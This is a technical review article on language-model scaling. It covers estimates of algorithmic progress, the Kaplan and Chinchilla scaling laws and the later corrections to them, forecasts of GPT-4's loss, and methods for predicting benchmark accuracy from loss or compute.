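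The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, although Ho and colleagues stress that they never observed so large a saving directly. The compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is slightly under two thirds of the combined growth when measured in orders of magnitude. In a second calculation, which averages each factor's contribution over the different sequences in which the factors could have changed, scaling up accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and better methods for the rest.

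Ho and colleagues also checked whether methods began to improve faster at some point. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but splitting the data at the start of 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020 usually showed only a marginal difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though their data might not show a smaller one. They put the transformer's contribution at a factor of 7.2, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about a fifth of the gain from better methods, or nearly two years of progress, which is well short of a discontinuity.

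These figures cover only text prediction and exclude fine-tuning, so they do not conflict with the faster progress on GLUE. Pretraining and fine-tuning let developers turn better text prediction into better test scores. Scores could therefore rise faster even if prediction kept improving at its old pace.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the missing factor of 22,000 by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements less than doubled the compute needed. Multiplying the individual gains gave a total factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, but the improvements overlapped, and their combined gain was only 7.9. Even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts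 designs, which use only part of the network for each token, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a 2023 model, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Developers also began dividing compute better between model size and training data after a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, which contributed a further factor of 3.7. All other changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

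Ho and colleagues' estimate was lower, at about 20 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from their formula, which gave the transformer almost the same advantage at every scale. Any extra benefit in large models would then have been counted as general progress over time or as an effect of compute. But Gundlach and colleagues' figure depends on extending a trend from tiny models to enormous ones, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the transformer's lead.

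### Why the division is ambiguous

Suppose the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls in proportion to C^−α for an old method and C^−β for a new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given loss, switching reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1−α/β). This factor grows with C, so no single number describes how much better the new method is.

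This means there is no single correct way to divide the credit. For example, a new design might improve a small training run as much as 8 times the compute would, and a run a million times larger as much as 350 times the compute would. A developer who moved from the small run with the old design to the large run with the new one would get a result that the old design would need 350 million times the original compute to match. If the developer changed the design first, the design contributed a factor of 8 and the added compute nearly 44 million. If the developer added compute first, compute contributed a factor of a million and the design 350. The start and end points are the same in both cases, so the results can't show which split is right.

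The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. A steady rate of "algorithmic progress" can therefore partly reflect growing compute, and a developer who stops scaling up would lose some of the apparent progress in methods.

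Later work has made the division less certain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examined the rise in MMLU scores from Meta's LLaMA-2-70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The gain was 2.5 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, and methods shared across the industry accounted for 0.7 of it. The rest came from scale, methods particular to each company, and differences between individual models. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han, compared model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with datasets from the same period. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were searching the whole web and using trained classifiers to select text that improved models. On what Patel and Han call a naive reading, better data contributed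 most of the progress between 2019 and 2024. Ho and colleagues' formula cannot separate better data from better use of data, so some of their 22,000 may come from better data.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some common assumptions could move such estimates by almost a factor of ten. Agreement between published estimates is also less reassuring than it looks. Three well-known estimates all imply that costs halve every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that two concern the cost of training a model and one the cost of running it.

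Progress on language-understanding tests clearly sped up after 2018. The evidence that the underlying ability to predict text also improved faster is weak, and nobody has found a way to determine how much of the improvement would have happened without larger budgets.

### Were researchers surprised?

The researchers who built the benchmarks predicted the direction of progress better than its speed. In 2018, Wang and colleagues included tasks with little labelled data in GLUE, expecting systems without pretraining or other outside knowledge to eventually fall behind. They also wrote that solving GLUE was beyond the methods of the time. Fifteen months later, the best system had passed the human baseline.

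In 2019, Wang and colleagues wrote that the gaps between their SuperGLUE baselines and people would be "challenging to close". The largest gap was 35 points, on a set of pronoun puzzles where people scored 100. T5 scored 93.8 on that set in October of that year. They also expected the remaining gap to be hard to close on RTE, the small entailment dataset on which GPT-1 had done badly. The best system at the time scored 86.3 and people scored 93.6, but T5 soon reached 92.5. Finally, they expected significant progress to require substantive innovations, but RoBERTa closed most of the gap with BERT's architecture and pretraining task. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) estimates that RoBERTa learned from about 28 billion words and T5 from 130 billion, compared with BERT's 3.3 billion.

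By late 2019, Bowman, who had worked on both benchmarks, doubted that anyone could build another of the same kind soon. In a talk that year, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, he asked whether models were improving faster than researchers could write hard tests. This is fair evidence that well-informed people were surprised, but it comes from one small group, who gave no dates or probabilities.

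Some of the surprise may also have come from out-of-date information. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was almost three years. On one SuperGLUE task, BERT did slightly worse than chance while DeBERTa scored 96 per cent, so a reader who relied on studies of BERT would have badly underestimated the models of 2021.

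## How well can pretraining loss be predicted?

Researchers have predicted pretraining loss much more accurately than they have predicted how soon models would pass particular tests. If the training method stays the same, the loss of a large run usually lies close to a curve fitted to smaller runs. Most of the serious errors have come from badly tuned small runs, inconsistent ways of counting parameters, and extending a curve too far beyond its data.

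These curves are power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. If doubling the training text cuts the loss by 4 per cent at a million words, it also cuts the loss by 4 per cent at a billion. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so researchers forecast the loss by extending the line.

### The first scaling laws

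Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured such lines at the Chinese company Baidu before GPT-1 appeared. They trained recurrent networks on samples containing between 0.1 and 40 per cent of a billion-word corpus and looked for the best model size for each sample. The loss fell in proportion to the number of words raised to the power −0.066. Each doubling of the data therefore cut the loss by about 4.4 per cent, and halving the loss would have taken nearly 40,000 times as much text. Existing theory predicted much faster improvement, with an exponent of −0.5 or −1. Changing the network moved the line up or down but left its slope almost the same.

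When the larger runs drifted above the line, Hestness and colleagues suspected poor settings, and further tuning brought the losses back to the line or just above it. Checking runs against the line is a useful way to find faults in training, but giving extra tuning to the runs that missed it also makes the line look more reliable than it was.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) combined model size and data size in one formula, with a power law for each and a constant for the error that increasing them cannot remove. They then used models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data to predict the results of full-sized models. On WikiText-103, a set of about 100 million words from Wikipedia, the relative error of these predictions averaged less than 5 per cent. The largest language model in these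 experiments had only 41 million parameters.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) extended the work to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It reported separate power laws relating loss to parameters, data and compute, with exponents of 0.076, 0.095 and 0.050. Doubling the parameter count lowered the loss by about 5 per cent when there was enough data. The shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

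Kaplan and colleagues also popularised a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Computing how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per parameter.

They used this estimate to work out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Other laboratories followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, was much larger than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

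### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were far too large for their budgets. At DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with a formula of the same kind as Rosenfeld and colleagues':

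L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with a perfect predictor. Nobody can be sure whether the next word in a sentence about Walden Pond will be "blue" or "clear", however well they know English. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

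The best division of compute follows from this formula. With a fixed budget C, the number of tokens is D = C/6N, so a larger model must train on less text. Substituting for D gives:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the model-size term shrinks and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1 per cent larger lowers the loss by as much as the resulting cut in data raises it. Solving for N and D gives:

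N_opt = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, so the loss above the floor also follows a power law:

L_opt − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent on compute is −0.154, so ten times as much compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above the floor.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the best model size in two ways that did not depend on this formula. In the more direct one, they set nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. The best size grew as C^0.49. The other method gave an exponent of 0.50 and the formula gave 0.46, all well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate as compute increases.

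To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using roughly as much compute as Gopher. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a model-size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163, and predicts a total loss of 1.94. For Gopher, the terms are 0.052 and 0.251, and the predicted total is 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower its predicted loss by 0.03, but its smaller dataset raises it by nearly 0.09.

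Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. On web pages, for example, its loss was 0.667 bits per byte, compared with 0.691 for Gopher. This supports the formula, but other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. Chinchilla also used a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model trained on four times as much data was also more likely to have seen some of the test text.

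### A mistake in the published constants

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula at Epoch AI. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, reading each loss to within about 0.01. They then refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

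| Model | Constants | Floor | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | Published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | Published | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | Refitted | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher | Refitted | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

The original fit had two faults. DeepMind's fitting program averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before reaching the best answer. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues had given an implausibly narrow range for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455, which was a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would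 have required about 600,000 training runs.

The refit changes the predicted losses by less than 0.04, but it lowers the optimal amount of training data from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20. The lower figure agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with the way they trained Chinchilla. With the refitted constants, both sides of the balance condition above are about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model was almost exactly the right size. With the published constants, the sides are 0.028 and 0.046, which would mean that the model should have been smaller and trained on more data.

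Such different constants can give similar losses because a higher floor (the lowest loss that any amount of scaling could reach) can make up for a smaller data term. The choice of constants hardly matters near the measured runs, but it matters far beyond them because the two versions' floors differ by 0.13, more than twice the predicted difference in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher.

Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in compute. By the refitted formula, Gopher's loss was only 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's, but a model of the best size could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

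### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues thought Kaplan and colleagues had made a mistake with the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every run, so shorter runs ended before the rate had fallen much.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result, then corrected one part of the method at a time. The table shows how the best model size grew with compute on RefinedWeb, a set of web pages.

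| Method | Exponent of compute |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute used by the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size instead, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.50 |

The learning rate schedule made little difference, and Porian and colleagues reached 0.50 without lowering the rate. The other corrections mattered more, mainly because of their effect on small models.

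Leaving out the output layer understated the compute of the largest models by about 10 per cent and that of the smallest by about 90 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from a low level, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. The number of tokens between updates was also too large for small models, which then had time for only a few hundred.

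Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Their count excluded the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens in the vocabulary. Embeddings are a negligible part of a very large model but half of a model with about 20 million parameters. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate runs in Kaplan and colleagues' size range and left out the embeddings, the exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embeddings.

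The two explanations are easier to reconcile than they look. Kaplan and colleagues found a raw exponent of 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 by correcting for the number of tokens between updates. Porian and colleagues set out to account for the raw figure, so they had a larger gap to explain.

The episode also shows why a good fit is weak evidence for a forecast. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the flawed method, a straight line explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size, but its slope was wrong because the errors changed smoothly with scale.

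Leaving out the floor causes a similar problem. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has no irreducible loss in its main formulas, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that nearly all studies that omit the floor report a compute exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, whatever the starting loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, which include a floor, give a similar fall of 13 per cent at a loss of 3, but only 4 per cent at a loss of 1.94. A forecaster working with small models could easily mistake one curve for the other.

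### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its results, the company predicted the model's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

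OpenAI says its forecast of GPT-4's pretraining loss was highly accurate. It published a chart of the fitted curve against the result, but no numerical error. It also withheld GPT-4's size, data and compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. One reported forecast is too few to show how often the method succeeds.

Still, an accurate forecast over a factor of 10,000 in compute is impressive, and two features of the project probably helped. First, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, the smallest runs used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, so the fitted data covered about a million-fold range. Second, OpenAI had designed its training methods to behave consistently at different scales, because tuning GPT-4 itself by trial and error was impractical. It trained the small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, so the forecast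 partly tested whether OpenAI had kept everything except scale the same.

Other evidence suggests that predictions become less accurate the further they extend beyond the compute used in the fitted runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) re-examined the runs behind the Chinchilla formula. The formula described the whole dataset well, but when the researchers fitted it to lower-compute runs and used it to predict higher-compute ones, its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found in 2022 that straight lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best runs led to different projections, so the true relationship was slightly curved.

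### How small can the trial runs be?

Developers want to use the smallest trial runs that give a reliable answer, but the published record is discouraging. In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that many omitted details needed to reproduce their results. They also refitted laws under different assumptions. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) summarises these tests as showing that the answer could change noticeably with the fitting program, its starting point and how heavily it penalised large errors. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer knew of no procedure that would guarantee a good fit.

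Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that the main problem with small models is poor tuning. Before training, a developer has to choose settings such as the learning rate, known as hyperparameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 67 million to 134 million, and made a final test at 268 million. They repeated the exercise with different numbers of hyperparameter combinations at each size, keeping the best results:

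| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Still no law that they could estimate reliably |
| 64 | A clear law, but imprecise forecasts |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need so much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations therefore has a 28 per cent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance with the larger one. A margin of 0.1 bits is wide, about four times the difference between Chinchilla and Gopher on web pages.

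Poor tuning can also bias a forecast. If only the small models do worse than they should, the fitted line is too steep and the predicted loss of the next model is too low. For example, when Porian and colleagues improved their settings, the loss of small models fell substantially, while that of larger ones hardly changed.

Other choices made less difference in Lourie and colleagues' experiments. They counted parameters in six ways, and each gave a reasonable law for the loss. This is compatible with the findings of Pearce and Song, who were studying how to divide compute. Near the best division, the loss changes little with model size, so a method can predict the loss well and still be wrong about the best size. Lowering the learning rate had little effect on the recommended size in Porian and colleagues' experiments, but it cut the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' loss forecasts by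 98 per cent.

Hundreds of training runs need little compute if the models are small. A model with 4 million parameters trains in less than an hour on one graphics processor. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

However, good tuning does not make long extrapolations safe. The accurate law was extrapolated from 34 million parameters to 268 million, a factor of eight in size, or about 64 in compute if data grows in proportion. Lourie and colleagues also fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss. Small models' losses are too far above the irreducible loss to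 reveal much about its value.

This uncertainty can reverse a conclusion about which design is better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original transformer had them after each main step, while most later designs have them before it. The later design did better at all the sizes where the laws were most reliable. But when the researchers estimated a separate loss floor for each design, the older one overtook the later one in the extrapolation, at sizes nobody had tested. When they estimated one floor for both, the later design stayed ahead. They favoured the later design, partly because it was also easier to tune, and they advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone.

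### What happens when the recipe changes

A loss law describes models built with a particular training text, vocabulary, architecture and tuning method. A laboratory that changes any of these may need new constants.

The constants in the Chinchilla formula change with the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to runs on C4, the web text that Raffel and colleagues cleaned for T5, and got an exponent of 0.353 for both model size and data. With those constants, the formula gives a loss of 2.02 for a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, but this can't be compared with the 1.94 on DeepMind's text. The best division of compute between model size and data can also change. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on computer code. Bi and colleagues (2024), cited by Besiroglu and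 colleagues, found that better data favoured larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

Loss is easier to predict when only the test text changes than when the training text changes. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. The losses on books and Wikipedia differed from the loss on web pages by a roughly constant amount, so all of them improved together.

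A new architecture may shift the curve or change its slope. The recurrent networks that Hestness and colleagues tested shared a slope, but Gundlach and colleagues later found that transformers gained an increasing advantage over LSTMs as compute grew. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied the Chinchilla formula to diffusion models, which fill in many positions of a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule suggests. A laboratory that kept the Chinchilla rule after switching to this design would make its models too large.

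The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one, so developers have to adjust such settings with scale even when the design stays the same. They can also fit power laws to the best settings, but this normally takes thousands of runs. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026) presents a method that chooses each new run by how much it should reduce uncertainty per unit of compute. The method found accurate laws with less than a tenth of the usual compute.

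Developers also train many models in ways that the original runs did not cover. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers often train a small model far past this point because it will be cheap to run. The 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, for example, was trained on nearly 6,000 tokens per parameter. The loss formula can predict the loss of such a model only by extrapolating to a very different balance of size and data. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that nearly all the text is new to the model, so it does not cover long training on repeated text.

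Theory offers little help in judging which changes are safe. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that researchers still cannot explain why the loss of language models follows a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect separate terms for model size and data, but had to estimate the exponents from experiments. A laboratory that makes a large change to its recipe has to train a new series of small models before it can trust the curve again.

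## Can benchmark scores be predicted from loss or compute?

OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, but it could not estimate from the loss alone how many programming problems the model would solve. That requires a formula linking loss or compute to the score. The best formulas have usually come within a few percentage points when the training recipe stays fixed and the small models already beat chance. On many other tests, scores change erratically as models grow, and it is hard to tell in advance which tests those will be.

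### Going through the loss

Most forecasters first predict how much probability a large model will give to the right answers, then use existing models to estimate the accuracy that corresponds to that probability.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of this kind for ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs (arithmetic operations). It took the best model at each compute budget and fitted a line relating compute to the log-probability of the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating log-probability to accuracy, adding models from the older Llama 2 family, which had been trained with more compute than the trial runs.

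The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, used about 3,800 times as much compute as the largest trial run. Meta reports that its forecast of the model's ARC Challenge score was only slightly too low. Despite the long extrapolation, this score was easy to predict because the finished model reached 96.9 per cent. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, even a large error in the predicted log-probability hardly changes the predicted accuracy. Meta showed the result for this benchmark only.

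*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict the scores of two larger models on eight benchmarks and reports the prediction errors. The predictions come from a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The two target models are OLMo 2 7B, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and OLMo 2 13B, trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1 per cent of the targets' combined compute.

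To get from model size and data to loss, they fitted the Chinchilla formula to the task loss, L, which is the per-byte negative log-probability of the correct answer that the Olmo 3 team later used too. To get from task loss to accuracy, they used:

accuracy = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

For MMLU, the fitted constants were a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. At a very high loss, the formula gives an accuracy of 26 per cent, which is about chance. Accuracy rises as the loss falls. It rises fastest at a loss of 0.62, where accuracy is 63 per cent and lowering the loss by 0.01 adds 0.9 points. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the right continuation of a description of an everyday event, k is 12.74, and the same reduction in loss adds as much as 2.3 points. The same error in predicted loss can therefore cause a much larger error in predicted accuracy on one test than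 on another.

The table gives the errors in percentage points. The last two columns show the results when Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the ordinary loss on C4 web text.

| Benchmark | Questions | Task loss, 7B model | Task loss, 13B model | Web-text loss, 7B model | Web-text loss, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
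| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

On the two ARC tests, the error arose in predicting task loss from model size. The formula overestimated the loss, by 13 to 16 per cent on ARC-Easy, and so underestimated the accuracy. Using web-text loss instead avoided this problem and gave a lower average error overall. Bhagia and colleagues still preferred task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have less noisy scores because they contain many questions. They also doubted that web-text loss would work for tasks unlike web text.

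They found that some tests gave unsteady results even between neighbouring checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from successive points in training. The more the largest ladder model's loss on a test fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints, the larger the error in converting loss to accuracy tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tests. A developer can measure this fluctuation before paying for the large run, as a warning that the prediction for a test may be less accurate.

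When the ladder's trial runs totalled 0.1 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, instead of 3.2 per cent, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3 per cent to about 12 per cent. When Bhagia and colleagues used the full ladder to predict a 32-billion-parameter model's scores, the errors were larger overall, but those on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

### The format of the question

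Bhagia and colleagues computed these MMLU scores from the loss of each possible answer's text, counting the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. The scores that developers usually advertise come from a different format, in which the model sees all the options and replies with a letter. Small models do no better than chance in that format, so the ladder had no trend to extrapolate.

The 7-billion-parameter model began to improve rapidly on the letter format after about 70,000 training steps, on every test at once. The larger model began to do so after about 20,000 steps (the next section covers such jumps). Bhagia and colleagues predicted the final letter-format scores on MMLU to within 0.4 points, but only by using checkpoints from the target models themselves. They needed about half of the smaller model's training run and a quarter of the larger one's, by which point a developer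 has already spent much of the money.

### Averages are easier than single tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They related the error rate to the loss with a simpler curve:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

They fitted the three constants to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the error rate of a model with 6.9 billion. The six models together used a twentieth of the larger model's compute. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate.

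| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 | 0.14 |
| RedPajama | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 | 0.05 |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 | 2.94 |

The average was far more predictable than any single test, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The 0.05 per cent error makes the method look more precise than it is. It rose to 10.6 per cent when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. They had also kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points. Such an average is useful for comparing training recipes, but not for predicting whether a model will be good at arithmetic.

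### GPT-4's programming score

OpenAI made its best-known score forecast on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. A program passes if it works, so the forecaster has no correct answer text whose probability could serve as a loss. OpenAI instead worked with the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and fitted a power law directly to compute:

−(mean of log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

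OpenAI fitted its predictions to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions before training finished, using only information from before the run. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

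Recording a forecast in advance is good practice, and few developers have done it publicly. But OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval problems, not the model's eventual score of 67.0 per cent. An average of logarithms depends heavily on the problems a model seldom solves. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. The ordinary average is 45.5 per cent, while the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 9.5 per cent. If the rate on the hard problem doubles to 2 per cent, the ordinary average rises only to 46 per cent, but the other figure rises to 13.4 per cent.

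The method also needs a pass rate above zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The forecast therefore excluded problems that the small models never solved.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) suggests that extrapolating across a factor of a thousand in compute is ambitious for this kind of forecast. The paper used smaller models and earlier checkpoints from Pythia, a family of openly released models, to predict the pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter version. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When the fit included only models with less compute than that, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

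### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that forecasters can skip the loss on other kinds of test too. At Apple, they fitted accuracy to compute with a formula that has only two constants:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy after a correction for guessing:

Q = (raw accuracy − chance accuracy)/(1 − chance accuracy)

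The correction rescales scores so that chance accuracy becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues estimated chance accuracy by averaging the scores of ten tiny models.

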